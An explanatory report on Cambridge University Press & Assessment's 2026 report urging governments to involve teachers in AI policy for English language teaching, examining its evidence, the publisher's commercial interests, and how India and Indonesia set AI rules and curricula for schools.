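# The Cambridge report on teachers' involvement in national AI education policies

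## Who makes AI policy for schools, and where Cambridge comes in

On 1 October 2026 Cambridge University Press & Assessment, the publishing and examining arm of the University of Cambridge, published *Shaping AI Policy and Practice in English Language Teaching*. English language teaching (ELT) means teaching English to people who have another first language. The report is about generative AI (GenAI) in ELT classrooms. GenAI systems produce text, images, sound or code in response to a request. The press reported three of the report's demands: that policymakers work with teachers on AI policy for schools, that they invest in teachers' professional learning, and that schools teach critical AI literacy as part of the curriculum. Khanna's *Cambridge Report Urges Teacher Involvement In Shaping India's AI Education Policy* (2026), published the same day, presented these as advice to the Indian government.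 Five days later The Jakarta Post published *Indonesian teachers need a say in school AI policies, Cambridge says* (2026). Cambridge English's own announcement, *Policymakers must give teachers a stronger voice on AI policy in schools*, names neither country in its headline and credits the report with eight principles for using AI in schools.

### The publisher

Khanna called the document an academic report. Its publisher belongs to a university but makes its money by selling books, courses and exams. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *Annual Report* (2025) divides the publisher's work into four lines. The academic line publishes research, university textbooks and Bibles. The English line, which announced the AI report, sells courses and tests to learners and teachers of English and runs the Cambridge Dictionary. International Education provides programmes and qualifications for pupils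 aged 3 to 19, and Cambridge calls itself the world's largest provider of these. The fourth line, Cambridge OCR, is an exam board for the United Kingdom.

In the year to 31 July 2025 these brought in £1,038 million, about 1% more than the year before, according to Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *Abstract of the financial statements* (2025). Profit after tax was £205.2 million, down from £236.4 million. Cambridge transferred £254.1 million to the University that year, which is more than it earned and four times the previous year's transfer. (It announced the next set of results, in Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026), on 10 November 2026.)

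*Chief Executive's overview*, by Phillips, lists 7,000 staff in 90 offices, operations in 170 countries and more than 10,000 "Cambridge schools", which teach Cambridge's international programmes. It also says Cambridge supports 100 million people a year, a figure that is hard to interpret because it combines people who use Cambridge in very different ways. The exam figures are firmer. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) gives over 12 million exam results for the year, and the University of Cambridge's *Annual Reports and Financial Statements 2024–25* gives more than 11 million grades. Cambridge International Education's *Cambridge International AS & A Level Entries Grow 5%* (2026) reports that nearly 705,000 students in 148 countries made 1.7 million entries for Cambridge's international exams in the June 2026 session.

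None of this gives Cambridge authority over a ministry in New Delhi or Jakarta. Its report is advice to governments from an interested party. Phillips lists among the year's launches a Teacher's Hub with generative AI features, the kind of product the report is about. Cambridge makes binding rules only for its own exams.

### Three terms

Capitel's *Everybody's talking about Gen AI, but what are English teachers saying?* quotes the Cambridge Dictionary's definition of generative AI, which is roughly a computer system with some human-like abilities that can produce text and images. TIRF (2025), a foundation for research on English language education, uses "AI" for any AI tool or system in society and "GenAI" for the tools with which students create material for their studies. This distinction is useful for anyone writing rules, because a school that forbids "AI" in homework has, read literally,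 forbidden spell-checkers and translation apps as well as chatbots, when it probably meant only some of these.

Generative AI also reached schools by an unusual route. An authority can keep interactive whiteboards out of classrooms by not buying them, but pupils can open a chatbot for free on their own phones, even if the government has made no decision about chatbots. Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *OECD Digital Education Outlook 2026*, a summary of a report by the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a club of mostly rich countries), identifies this widespread adoption outside institutions' control as the difference from earlier waves of educational technology.

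*Professional learning* is training and continuing study for teachers already in the job. The OECD (2026) asks education authorities for "sustained" professional learning, which presumably means more than a single session. It wants this because its researchers conclude that generative AI can help pupils learn when clear teaching principles guide its use, but that when pupils simply hand their tasks over to it, their performance improves without any gain in learning. In an English class, this means that the essays get better without the pupils' English improving, and a teacher who sees only the essays may not notice for months.

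*Critical AI literacy* is the ability to question how an AI system works, whom it serves and when not to use it. It goes beyond knowing how to operate the system. Suppose a pupil in Chennai asks a chatbot to correct her essay, and it replaces "prepone", an ordinary word in Indian English, with "bring forward". Critical literacy would lead her to ask whose English the system treats as normal, where her essay is now stored, and whether she would have learned more by finding the mistakes herself.

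### Who decides whether a pupil may use a chatbot for an English essay

In most countries, bodies at several levels each decide part of the AI policy for schools. The question of whether a pupil may use a chatbot for an English essay shows how these parts fit together. The division below is typical, though no country follows it exactly.

| Level | What it usually decides | Its part in the essay question |
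|---|---|---|
| Ministry of education | National rules and guidance, funding, what a supplier must prove | Whether pupils of this age may use chatbots at school at all |
| Curriculum body | What pupils should be able to do by the end of each year | Whether the goal is to write unaided or to write well with tools |
| Exam board | The conditions of exams and of coursework that counts towards a grade | Whether an essay made with a chatbot can earn marks |
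| State or district | Local rules, purchases, training days | Which chatbot, if any, pupils can reach through a school account |
| School | Its own policy, permitted tools, penalties | Whether homework and classwork follow different rules, and how a pupil declares help |
| Teacher | The task itself | Whether this essay happens at home with a chatbot or in class with a pen |

Governments have taken very different approaches to classroom technology. An earlier Cambridge paper, *Exploring the Impact of Generative AI on Language Education*, contrasts the Swedish government's move from digital devices back to printed books with the Singaporean education ministry's work on uses for AI.

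Indonesia has tried to settle much of its AI policy for schools at the national level. In March 2026 seven ministers signed a joint decree on digital technology and AI that covers early childhood through higher education, as ANTARA's *Indonesia sets rules for AI, digital tech use in education* reports. Accounts differ on what the decree means for the essay. RRI's *AI Should Be a Learning Aid, Lawmaker Urges Clear Rules for Schools* says it prohibits pupils from elementary through high school from using chatbots such as ChatGPT. Asia Education Review's *Indonesia Sets Regulations for AI and Digital Tech in Education* (2026) says it restricts applications that give instant answers but encourages educational technology, with guidelines that vary by age. Hetifah Sjaifudian, who chairs the parliamentary commission for education, likewise praised it as a limit on "instant AI", in VOI's *Commission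 X of the DPR supports the SKB 7 Ministers*. If the first account is right, a sixteen-year-old in Jakarta may not use a chatbot for her essay, and her teacher has nothing left to decide. Under the second, a teacher could still ask whether a program that comments on a draft, but will not write one, counts as instant.

The Lithuanian Ministry of Education, Science and Sport's *Guidelines on the use of AI have been developed* proposes that every school draw up a list of permitted AI tools for its head to approve. The ministry supplies a model list and excludes any tool that recognises emotions, tracks biometric data or lacks a declaration of compliance with data protection rules. It also explains how to label AI-generated text. One school could therefore permit a tool that another in the same town forbids, and both would be following national policy.

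Ministries influence which AI tools schools use through procurement and funding as well as rules. EdTech Hub's *Teachers in the Lead Toolkit* (2026), a guide to developing AI tools with teachers, points out that ministry officials decide what gets funded, what vendors have to demonstrate and what procurement (how a government or school chooses and buys a tool) requires. Their decisions about ownership, recurring costs and investment in local languages determine whether a tool stays in use after its pilot. If a country permits chatbots in every classroom but doesn't pay for one that works in the local language, the chatbots may be useful only to pupils who are comfortable in English.

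Cambridge has power of its own as an exam board, and exam boards deserve more attention in this debate than they get. A school that enters pupils for a Cambridge qualification has to follow Cambridge's conditions. Phillips believes that students in an exam hall must show what they can do themselves, not what their AI tool can do. If the whole grade depends on a supervised exam, a chatbot at home is a study aid of uncertain value, and relying on it too heavily will hurt a pupil's result. Coursework that counts towards the grade is a harder problem for the board. Many schools raised it when Cambridge asked them about AI, according to Cambridge International's *Artificial intelligence in education*. They discussed changing coursework so that the tasks depend on analysis and evaluation. That would change what teachers set and what pupils write, even if no ministry had issued a rule.

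Where the upper levels set no policy or only a vague one, teachers have to decide for themselves. *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear* (Constantin, 2026) collects figures from Stanford University's AI Index showing that four in five American students use AI for schoolwork, half of American schools have no policy on it, and 6% of teachers call their school's policy clear. Schools with money and freedom do not necessarily manage better. *International schools are adopting AI at pace* (Tes, 2026) describes research finding that many international schools now use tools such as Google Gemini, but few routinely assess the risks or involve their boards in decisions about AI strategy. The Jakarta Post calls teaching the use of AI "the quiet responsibility of teachers", which seems an accurate description of what happens when no one else sets a clear policy.

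Many teachers do not want this freedom, or at least not all of it. Free Press Journal's *India's AI Education Push Faces Readiness Gap* reports an Indian survey in which 91% of teachers wanted clear rules for pupils' use of AI in academic work. Essays have been a particular concern in India's language classrooms. The experts in Hindustan Times' *AI in Classrooms* (2026) want schools to set rules by age, with AI helping pupils with their own writing but never replacing it. TIRF offers institutions sample policies with examples of acceptable and unacceptable use. A demand for teachers to have more influence over policy is therefore compatible with teachers wanting somebody else to write the policy down and defend it when a parent complains.

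### What "involving teachers" can mean

People who agree that governments should involve teachers may be agreeing about very little, because the phrase covers at least three arrangements.

Under *consultation*, those in charge ask teachers for their views but make the decisions themselves. Cambridge's inquiry among its schools is an example, because it was up to Cambridge what to do about their requests. The schools asked for guidance, training (including webinars for parents and students), an AI syllabus and "a Cambridge ChatGPT" to help them find resources. Cambridge wrote that it should engage teachers on coursework as it redeveloped its syllabuses.

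*Co-design* means making a tool or policy together with teachers, who share in the decisions. *An AI Policy Isn't a Playbook* (Tench, Weinstein and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard's Center for Digital Thriving, offers five classroom activities that educators and young people helped to design. It draws on a nationally representative survey of more than 1,000 American teachers and principals, and on interviews with 12 educators and 31 young people. A survey can represent the views of a country's teachers, but only on the questions somebody thought to ask. Co-design gives a few people much more influence, but they may not be typical, since teachers who volunteer to design AI activities are probably keener on AI than their colleagues.

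A *formal share in the decision* gives teachers or their representatives a vote or a veto. The Lithuanian list of permitted tools illustrates the difference. If the head circulates a draft list and invites comments, the teachers are being consulted. If the English teachers try out several chatbots with their classes and write the list with the head, they are co-designing it. Teachers have a formal share only if the school's rules require a majority of the staff to approve each tool. The three arrangements look much alike until the head wants a chatbot on the list and the English department does not. Under consultation or co-design, the head can still add it, though this loses some goodwill. Under a formal share, the head needs the staff's approval.

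Co-design can therefore give teachers a great deal of work and little power. Whoever controls the money may drop what teachers have made, and if EdTech Hub is right about where the fate of pilots is decided, that is usually the ministry. EdTech Hub also wants teacher engagement to be "structural rather than occasional". It thinks the organisations standing between developers and schools are usually best placed to achieve this, since they control how regularly the two sides meet. Regular contact surely helps, but a ministry could consult teachers often and still never change its decisions.

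Cambridge's published wording doesn't specify which of these it wants. Cambridge asks for "a stronger voice" in its headline, and The Jakarta Post's headline uses the phrase "a say". Consultation would satisfy the first, and perhaps the second. Khanna reports something more specific, that teachers and learners should contribute to the design, procurement, implementation and evaluation of GenAI tools. Contributing to design sounds like co-design. Contributing to procurement is less clear, because an official signs the contract, and a teacher's part might be anything from answering a questionnaire about the shortlist to sitting on the panel that scores the bids. A ministry that ran one online survey before buying a chatbot could claim to have done what Cambridge asked, and a teachers' union could dispute that with as good a case.

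## What the Cambridge report recommends and what it rests on

The most specific demand in the press coverage is that teachers take part in designing and buying AI tools. Khanna includes it in her five key points, which are the fullest press account of what Cambridge recommends. These points are a journalist's selection, not the report's eight principles, and it would be a mistake to reconstruct the principles from them. Neither her points nor the headline and one-line summary from Cambridge English give the wording of the principles, the authors' names or the method.

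### The recommendations

The Cambridge report recommends professional learning that prepares teachers both to use AI effectively in class and to "critically engage" with the tools. One course may not do both. An afternoon on generating worksheets shows teachers how to use AI but not how to critique it, while a teacher who has spent a term examining how chatbots fail might sensibly decide to use them less. A ministry that counts trained teachers would count both courses the same way.

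The headlines in India and Indonesia are about teachers, but the recommendation on tools also covers learners. Pupils can help to evaluate a chatbot, for instance by showing which of its explanations confuse them. It is less clear what a twelve-year-old would add to negotiations over where a supplier stores its data.

Besides critical AI literacy, Khanna calls for "human-centred" outcomes, ethical use, robust safeguards and equitable access to high-quality AI tools. Safeguards and equitable access compete when money is short. A ministry can protect pupils from bad chatbots and treat them all alike by banning chatbots at school, but then pupils with a phone and a data plan will use them at home and the others won't. If it instead pays for a safe, good tool and starts with the schools that have reliable internet, the better-off schools will be ahead for years.

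The Cambridge report recommends that teachers shape policy, but it also recommends much of what the policy should contain, and these recommendations can conflict. Suppose a ministry consults its teachers properly and they reply that the timetable is full and they would rather have smaller classes than lessons in AI literacy. The ministry can then follow one recommendation only by ignoring another. A defender of the report could answer that most teachers would in fact choose what it recommends, or that some rules, such as those on children's data, should bind everybody whatever teachers prefer. The second answer seems right, but it means that teachers' influence has limits, and a ministry would need to know where they are.

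### One report, two national stories

Khanna's article opens with what policymakers in India should do, but the recommendation on tools that she reports two paragraphs later concerns "teachers and learners worldwide". The Jakarta Post's headline mentions Indonesian teachers, while its summary refers to teachers "in Indonesia and worldwide". The simplest explanation is that a general report was adapted for each country. Cambridge's press office may have sent out local versions, or the editors may have added the country themselves. The Jakarta Post credits the article to its news desk rather than a named reporter, which is common for stories built on a press release.

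This is an inference, and one phrase counts slightly against it. Khanna writes that Cambridge found a need to "build on initial efforts" in teachers' professional learning. The Cambridge report may take account of what India has already done, though the phrase would fit almost any government that has run some teacher training.

An Indian reader learns less from the advice if the report is general. "Indian policymakers should work with teachers" is then like "Indian drivers should wear seat belts". It holds for India because it holds everywhere, and nobody has found that Indian ministries neglect their teachers more than others do. Showing that would require a separate look at who sat on the committees and what they changed.

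### Research or expert advice?

Khanna uses research terms such as "analysis" and "found", but she then lists recommendations, which can rest on anything from a controlled trial to a conversation among experienced colleagues.

An earlier report on AI in English teaching by the British Council, the United Kingdom's organisation for cultural relations, shows what a reader would want to know about a report's evidence. *The future of AI in English language teaching and learning*, a blog post from the British Educational Research Association (BERA), says the report included a review of 43 research studies, a survey of 1,348 English teachers worldwide and interviews with 19 "key witnesses". With these figures a reader can ask who answered the survey, what the studies measured and whether the witnesses had a commercial interest.

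Khanna's key points include no such figures. Cambridge does have its own research to draw on, including the survey and focus groups with 386 teachers in 70 countries that Capitel describes. But judging by the coverage, the recommendations are best treated as expert advice from an organisation that has long worked with English teachers. That advice is useful, but it isn't evidence that pupils learn more, or that policies work better, when a government follows it.

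### What Cambridge had already argued

Several of the ideas are older than the report. Cambridge University Press & Assessment had already published a statement called *The Cambridge approach to generative AI and assessment*. In it, Rod Smith, who runs Cambridge's international education business, said that Cambridge was "developing key principles and practices" for the ethical use of AI. Jill Duffy, chief executive of its British exam board, promised that "we will listen to schools and colleges", which is consultation, the weakest form of involvement.

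In *Generative AI and Language Education* (2024), Galaczi and Luckin aimed to provide the critical perspective they thought policy and practice should start from. Policymakers came last on their list of six intended audiences, after learners, teachers, teacher educators, textbook developers and test developers, but by 2026 they were in the headline. The 2024 paper offered considerations and questions as a basis for decisions, and announced further papers on learning, teaching, assessment and ethics.

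One of the later Cambridge papers, by Macinska and Vinkler (2025), includes a practical checklist for choosing AI tools, according to TESL Ontario's *The Role of AI in Language Learning*, a summary for English teachers in Canada. The checklist is for a teacher choosing a tool for her own class. The 2026 recommendation would also involve her in deciding what an education authority buys for everyone, which takes different skills and much more time.

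In another publication, not limited to English, Cambridge University Press & Assessment asked readers who needs to be "more involved in policy" in their education system and what effective engagement would look like. This is a better question than most coverage of the 2026 report raises, because it covers how people are involved as well as whether they are.

### The six ethical principles of 2025

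The closest forerunner of the eight principles is a list of six in Pastorino-Campos and Saville's *Ethical AI for language learning and assessment*. The list sets out what companies and exam boards should do when they use AI to teach or test a language. It came from a systematic review that Pastorino-Campos carried out with Galaczi for Cambridge English. A systematic review gathers the literature on a question by a stated procedure, so the list's origin can be described.

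Three existing frameworks influenced the review. The Institute for Ethical AI in Education, a British body, published nine objectives after a global summit and two years of international roundtables. Fjeld and colleagues, at Harvard University, condensed AI policy documents from governments, companies and civil society into eight principles for AI in general. Nguyen and colleagues did the same for education policy documents and arrived at seven. The three lists mostly overlap, with privacy, fairness, transparency and human control recurring under slightly different names. The number of headings in Cambridge's 2026 report, eight, therefore doesn't indicate what the report contains, since splitting or merging headings could produce anywhere from six to ten.

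| Principle (2025) | What the provider of a test or course should do | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Validity and reliability | Show that AI scores meet the standard of skilled human examiners | The provider may shrink the test to what the technology does well, for example by using only informal reading texts |
| Fairness, equity and justice | Train systems on data that represent the learners, and keep checking for bias | Learners without internet access gain nothing from a fair system |
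| Consent, privacy and data security | Explain what data it collects and why, and get explicit consent first | Consent means little unless users understand the explanation |
| Transparency and explainability | Tell candidates whether a person or a machine marked them, and explain the result | Full disclosure helps cheats, and the most accurate models may be the hardest to explain |
| Accountability | Name who is responsible for each decision about the system | People readily credit machines with understanding, which blurs who is to blame |
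| Sustainability | Ask whether the task needs AI at all, or a less energy-hungry kind | Renewable energy may not keep up with demand |

The fairness principle matters a great deal for countries like India and Indonesia. Pastorino-Campos and Saville cite an experiment in which Atari and colleagues (2023) compared a GPT model's answers to the World Values Survey with those of people in many countries. The model's answers were closest to those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. This pattern may be weaker in newer models, but a ministry can still ask any supplier which learners its training data represent. Pastorino-Campos and Saville suggest curating the data carefully and sometimes using a smaller model that fits the population in question.

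The headline versions of the principles also call for caution, because the fifth is that language learning "must remain a human endeavour" in the summary but accountability in the body. The link given in the summary is that human oversight makes it clearer who is responsible. Still, a ministry could satisfy one and fail the other. It might keep teachers at the centre of every lesson without deciding who answers for a wrong AI-generated grade, or name a responsible official for a system that has pushed teachers aside.

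Teachers have only a modest part in the 2025 paper. Pastorino-Campos and Saville want diverse teams to develop AI applications "in consultation with a variety of stakeholders", and they suggest that educators press policymakers and technology companies to pay attention to energy use. The 2026 recommendation goes further. Its wording probably derives from their description of the British institute's checklists as covering the "procurement, implementation and evaluation" of AI products for education. Khanna lists the same three stages in the same order, with design added in front. These are common terms for the stages of a purchase, so the match may be a coincidence. But the checklists were a guide for people without technical training who had to choose and use a product, and the 2026 recommendation would bring teachers and learners into those same stages.

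A more important change is who has to act. The 2025 principles are mostly duties of providers, including Cambridge. A school in Jakarta can ask Cambridge whether a machine marked a pupil's speaking test, and can complain if it gets no answer. The recommendations that reached the press in 2026 fall mainly on governments, and Cambridge breaks no commitment if a ministry ignores them.

### From English lessons to the whole school

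The report's title is about English language teaching, but Cambridge English's headline is about "AI policy in schools". There are good reasons to doubt that findings about English language teaching apply to AI policy across schools.

English teachers are unusually exposed to generative AI. Cambridge International received almost 300 responses when it asked teachers and heads of department in its schools about AI. Many came from English teachers, who seemed to feel most affected by tools that generate text, and many came from art teachers, who commented on image generators. Responding was voluntary, so the pattern shows who felt strongly and doesn't measure the effect on each subject. But it makes sense, because a history teacher who suspects that a pupil used a chatbot to write an essay can still find out what she knows about history by asking her. In an English lesson, the writing itself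 is what the pupil is learning to do.

Some of the dangers are also specific to languages. Pavilion ELT's *Unlocking AI's potential in teaching and learning* warns of "linguistic homogenisation", in which standardised norms push aside the many varieties of English. Chemistry teachers have no equivalent worry about facts such as boiling points, but history teachers might worry about whose account of the past a chatbot gives.

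The case for keeping humans at the centre doesn't automatically transfer to other subjects either. Pastorino-Campos and Saville base it partly on the belief that learning and using a language is central to being human. Similarly, Cambridge English's *Generative AI for English* commits Cambridge to a communicative approach to language learning, with attention to its social and emotional side. It would be hard to defend keeping humans at the centre of bookkeeping on those grounds. A maths teacher who wants pupils to do algebra by hand needs another argument, probably that they will not learn it otherwise.

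However, much of AI policy doesn't depend on the subject being taught. A school usually buys a chatbot licence for everyone, and the contract's data terms are the same in every subject. Most of the training teachers need on privacy, or on how a chatbot can be fluent but wrong, is also the same across subjects. Cambridge's ethical principles for language teaching came from frameworks for education and for AI in general, so applying some of them to the whole school only returns them to a more general use.

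Pastorino-Campos and Saville cite Holmes and Tuomi's warning that general AI principles need more specific content before anyone applies them to education, because education raises its own questions: what learning is for, which teaching method to choose, what role technology should have in relation to teachers, and who gets access to education. At least the first two vary by subject. By the same reasoning, principles developed for teaching English would need reworking before they are applied to physics.

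The recommendation to involve teachers still holds for subjects other than English, and the differences between subjects strengthen it, because they are a reason to ask the people who teach them. But English teachers can't be assumed to speak for the rest. If a ministry consulted a panel of English teachers and then wrote homework rules for every subject, it would be following Cambridge's advice only in form, and physics teachers would be right to object.

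### The publisher's interest

In the Cambridge report, an organisation that sells teacher training recommends that governments spend more on it. The menu on Cambridge English's page about generative AI includes qualifications for English teachers (CELTA, DELTA and the Teaching Knowledge Test), English tests such as IELTS and Linguaskill, and consultancy.

Cambridge also has products related to the other recommendations. In a booklet on AI literacy, Cambridge University Press & Assessment gives examples of what pupils should be able to do at each stage of learning, which authors could use in teaching materials. If governments put AI literacy into the curriculum, schools will need such materials, and Cambridge publishes textbooks. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *Generative AI* explains that it is also building AI tools to save teachers time and that it licenses its publications for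 training large language models. Cambridge calls licensing the "fair, ethical and legal route" and objects to Meta's use of pirated books. This is a respectable view, though Cambridge also earns money from licensing.

Cambridge has links to technology companies. Two weeks after the report came out, Press & Assessment's Chief AI Officer was due to be one of the opening speakers at a conference on AI in education in Cambridge. Cambridge AI in Education Summit's *Programme* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing and AI, as sponsor of the welcome reception, and includes two of its staff and the chair of Press & Assessment's board among the speakers. There is nothing improper in this, but Cambridge is involved in the market for educational AI.

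Other publishers have given governments similar advice. In 2023, Oxford University Press called on governments to help schools with AI and recommended "quality resources", which publishers sell, according to The Free Press Journal's *49% Of Teachers Not Prepared For AI Impact, Need Urgent Support*. HMH, an American schoolbook publisher, says in *AI in education* that it wants policies that put educators at the centre and tools that "serve teachers first". Cambridge and these two publishers may all be right, but they share a commercial interest, so their agreement adds little to the case.

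Even the demand that teachers have a say, which looks disinterested, may help established publishers. Teachers already know Cambridge's books and exams, so if they have more influence over purchases, a familiar publisher will probably do better against a start-up or a free tool that the ministry builds itself.

One decent reply to all this is that organisations with quite different interests want the same thing. In *An urgent call for educator voice in AI and EdTech*, published by Britain's National Education Union, education unions call for educators and their unions to be central to every stage of AI adoption, from policy and design through procurement to evaluation. Khanna's article lists almost the same stages. Unions have an interest too, since they would like a say in most things that affect their members. But they don't need governments to buy more courses or textbooks, and they are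 more explicit than Cambridge about who should speak for teachers. Their support counts for more here than the British Council's. The British Council published ten principles for AI in English teaching a year before Cambridge's eight (*Human-centred approach to AI in education*, 2025), but it sells English courses itself.

Some of Cambridge's proposals would also restrain Cambridge. Machine marking is cheap, but keeping a human involved and collecting evidence that AI scores are as good as those of skilled examiners would both reduce the saving. A cynic would point out that a high standard also keeps rivals out, because Cambridge already employs skilled examiners and a new competitor does not. Saville has been frank that ethics is also good for business, telling FE News that without an ethical framework, AI in English teaching "risks losing credibility and people's trust". High standards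 can protect both candidates and established exam providers, and a candidate whose visa depends on a test score has reason to want them even if they also help Cambridge.

A government can follow the advice without buying anything from Cambridge. It can train teachers through its own colleges, have its own curriculum body write the AI literacy lessons, and put local teachers on the panel that compares suppliers, including Cambridge. Cambridge's commercial interest is therefore a weak objection to involving and training teachers in general, but a much stronger objection to advice on which provider to choose or how much training to buy.

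## What India and Indonesia have decided, and what part teachers had

India and Indonesia had already made their main decisions about AI in schools when Cambridge published its advice. India had launched a curriculum in computational thinking and AI that begins in Class 3, when pupils are about eight. Indonesia had made coding and AI an elective from Grade 5 and then restricted pupils' use of chatbots. Teachers in both countries have a large part in carrying out these decisions. They seem to have had little part in making them in India, where the names of the people who wrote the curriculum are public. Their part in Indonesia's decisions is harder to judge.

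### India's route to Class 3

The Indian policy goes back to the National Education Policy 2020 (NEP), the central government's plan for the whole education system. It lists AI among the emerging fields in which India should lead, along with data analytics and 3-D machining, and proposes that pupils learn about some of these. A national curriculum framework took up the idea in 2023 but left most of the practical questions open, such as how many hours AI should get and which teachers should teach it.

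The Central Board of Secondary Education (CBSE), an exam board and curriculum body under the education ministry, has answered many of these questions. Its schools include private ones and those that the central government runs, but most Indian schools follow a state board.

CBSE already offered AI to older pupils. In draft replies to questions from members of Parliament, CBSE (2026) describes short AI modules for Classes 6 to 8, a 12-hour introduction for Class 8 and an optional subject in Classes 9 to 12. In 2025–26 about 790,000 pupils took the optional subject in Classes 9 and 10, but only about 50,000 did in Classes 11 and 12, when university entrance exams probably leave less time for it.

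According to Careers360, 18,839 CBSE schools offer AI to younger classes, starting from Class 6. In response to questions from Parliament, CBSE said that 95,931 pupils from 978 schools had completed at least one of the modules for these classes. The two counts may cover different periods, but if they are roughly comparable, only about one in twenty of the schools that offer AI has pupils who have finished a module.

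In autumn 2025 India's education ministry announced that all schools would teach AI and computational thinking from Class 3 in the 2026–27 school year, NDTV reported. However, the Central Board of Secondary Education (CBSE) can set a curriculum only for its own schools. Dharmendra Pradhan, then education minister, launched the CBSE curriculum for Classes 3 to 8 on 1 April 2026. The ministry's press release, *Union Education Minister launches CBSE's new curriculum on Computational Thinking* (2026), quotes him calling it a "transformative step".

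The curriculum was launched before most of the preparation was done. On 12 May Sanjay Kumar, the ministry's top official for schools, said that the curriculum was in place, that teachers would train during the summer break and that lessons would begin once schools reopened, according to News On AIR's *NCERT & CBSE jointly introduced computational thinking and AI curriculum* (2026). Schools therefore had the curriculum for the first weeks of the school year but were not yet expected to teach it.

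In October, the National Council of Educational Research and Training (NCERT), which writes the national textbooks, released an introductory AI module for Classes 9 to 12. The 20-hour module covers machine learning, deepfakes, data privacy and ethical use, according to Deccan Chronicle's *NCERT Introduces 20-Hour AI Module For Classes 9 To 12* (2026). India therefore has official teaching material on AI or its foundations for every class from 3 to 12, though that does not show how many classrooms have used it.

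### Who wrote the Indian curriculum

CBSE names the ten members of its expert committee in its curriculum, *Computational Thinking and Artificial Intelligence*. Seven are academics, most of them in engineering or data science. The chair, Karthik Raman, and one other member are from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras. Two are from Azim Premji University, and one of them works on mathematics education. An eighth is a CBSE official. CBSE calls the remaining two "field experts" and lists their degrees, which range from engineering and management to advertising and 3D animation.

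The list identifies none of the ten as a schoolteacher, although the curriculum depends on existing teachers of mathematics and other subjects. Some of the ten may have taught in schools earlier in their careers, and NCERT, which has long experience with school textbooks, also contributed. But a teacher with 45 pupils in Class 3 could have told the committee, for instance, how practical it is to assess them by treasure hunt, one of the methods CBSE suggests.

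The Indian government did consult others. On 29 October 2025 it brought together experts from CBSE, NCERT, two organisations that run central government schools and the education departments of the states and territories, according to NDTV. The two school organisations employ thousands of teachers and know a good deal about their work, but they are a poor substitute for the teachers themselves on questions such as workload, where the interests of employers and employees differ.

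On AI in education generally, the Ministry of Education describes wide consultations with academia, industry, civil society and government bodies, and a discussion between the minister and founders of AI start-ups. It doesn't mention teachers specifically, though they could come under "academia" or "civil society", and a state's delegation might have included some.

It is also unclear how much any consultation could still have changed. The ministry had announced the starting age and year by the time the committee was at work, so only content and method were still open. In a draft reply prepared for 1 April 2026, CBSE wrote that it was "exploring" the subject for Classes 3 to 8 and that its approach was subject to further consultations and approvals. Pradhan launched the finished curriculum that same day, which would have left teachers no time to take part in those consultations. The reply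 was only a draft, however, and whoever wrote it may have been working from an old text.

Companies had a clearer role in CBSE's earlier AI courses. According to its draft replies, CBSE designed the curriculum and textbooks for its AI subject with Intel, IBM, Microsoft, private schools and others. If the private schools sent practising teachers, those teachers may have had more influence on this optional subject for older pupils than teachers had on the curriculum for Classes 3 to 8.

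Teachers get some room to make materials. An official reply to Parliament in December 2025 described NCERT's efforts to train teachers to develop digital resources such as videos and online modules, according to Kashmir Life's *Centre Launches Nationwide AI Teacher-Training Push Ahead of New CBSE Curriculum Rollout*. This could amount to co-design of the lessons, in the sense used earlier, but it gives teachers no say in what the lessons are for.

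### What Indian teachers have to teach

Most of the new curriculum is about computational thinking, which means breaking a problem into steps that a person or a machine can follow. In one of CBSE's examples, pupils make the largest possible four-digit number from a grid of digits, using only one digit from each row and column. If they choose the wrong 9, they can't use the 8 they need next. The example comes from *Computational Thinking & Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a CBSE webinar that introduced the curriculum to schools on 28 April.

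| Classes | Hours a year | Subject matter | Who teaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | 50 | Computational thinking, inside mathematics and The World Around Us | The teachers of those subjects |
| 6–8 | 40 | Advanced computational thinking | Mathematics, science and social science teachers |
| 6–8 | 20 | Introduction to AI | The computer teacher |
| 6–8 | 40 | Two projects that combine subjects | The computer teacher, with the others |

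Over six years this comes to 450 hours, including 60 hours of lessons on AI itself. The projects take up another 120 hours and may involve AI tools, but the examples CBSE gave in its webinar are mainly data-handling exercises: weather across the Indian states in Class 6, a weekly meal plan in Class 7 and sports results in Class 8.

The argument for this order is that computational thinking is the foundation for understanding AI. Teaching eight-year-olds with puzzles before telling them about machine learning seems sensible. The drawback is that a pupil in Class 5 who already asks a chatbot for answers will get no AI lessons until the following year. CBSE recognises that many pupils are in this position, and its webinar describes students who use generative tools for homework with "very low awareness" of how they work.

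In Classes 3 to 5, teachers are supposed to fit the new questions into their existing lessons. CBSE provides pupils' handbooks that follow the chapters of the mathematics textbook, and teachers' handbooks with solutions and suggestions for discussion. The questions avoid vocabulary that a mathematics teacher wouldn't know. This approach is considerate and probably the only way to reach so many classrooms quickly, but it also depends on teachers having time to spare in those lessons. CBSE says the 50 hours add no load because they come out of existing periods, but time spent on grid puzzles is taken from other work unless the puzzles teach the same mathematics equally well.

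The computer teacher in Classes 6 to 8 has a harder job. In Class 6 she has to explain supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples. CBSE suggests comparing labelled examples to notebooks with pupils' names on them, and unlabelled data to notebooks without names, which a teacher has to sort by handwriting. In Class 7 she moves on to regression, classification and clustering, and pupils have to explain what AI bias is and recognise situations where it could lead to unfair results. She also assesses the projects, which account for 40 of the 100 hours. Four weeks after the launch, CBSE still described the project list and its marking guides as "coming soon".

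The curriculum offers more a principle than a rule on whether a pupil may use a chatbot for an essay. CBSE wants pupils to learn to recognise when relying on AI becomes "cognitive over-reliance". A teacher can build a good discussion around that principle, but can't use it to settle an argument with a parent about a mark.

Language is another difficulty. CBSE introduced the curriculum in English, and Pradhan called at the launch for versions in Indian languages, as News On AIR's *Union Education Minister Dharmendra Pradhan calls for introducing CT & AI* (2026) reports. Until those versions exist, a teacher who works in Tamil or Marathi has to translate the handbook as well as teach from it. Teachers plainly have something to contribute to the translation, because many of the letter puzzles, unlike the notebook comparison, don't work in every language.

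### A day here, half a day there

CBSE made computational thinking and AI its training theme for 2026–27 in a notice of 9 April, according to The Free Press Journal's *CBSE To Implement 'Computational Thinking & AI' Curriculum For Classes 3–8* (2026). The training formats in CBSE's webinar are short. District and regional workshops each last one day, and a district workshop counts as six hours of professional learning. Selected "lead schools" organise half-day expert talks, which count as three hours. Teachers can also watch educational videos on a government television channel.

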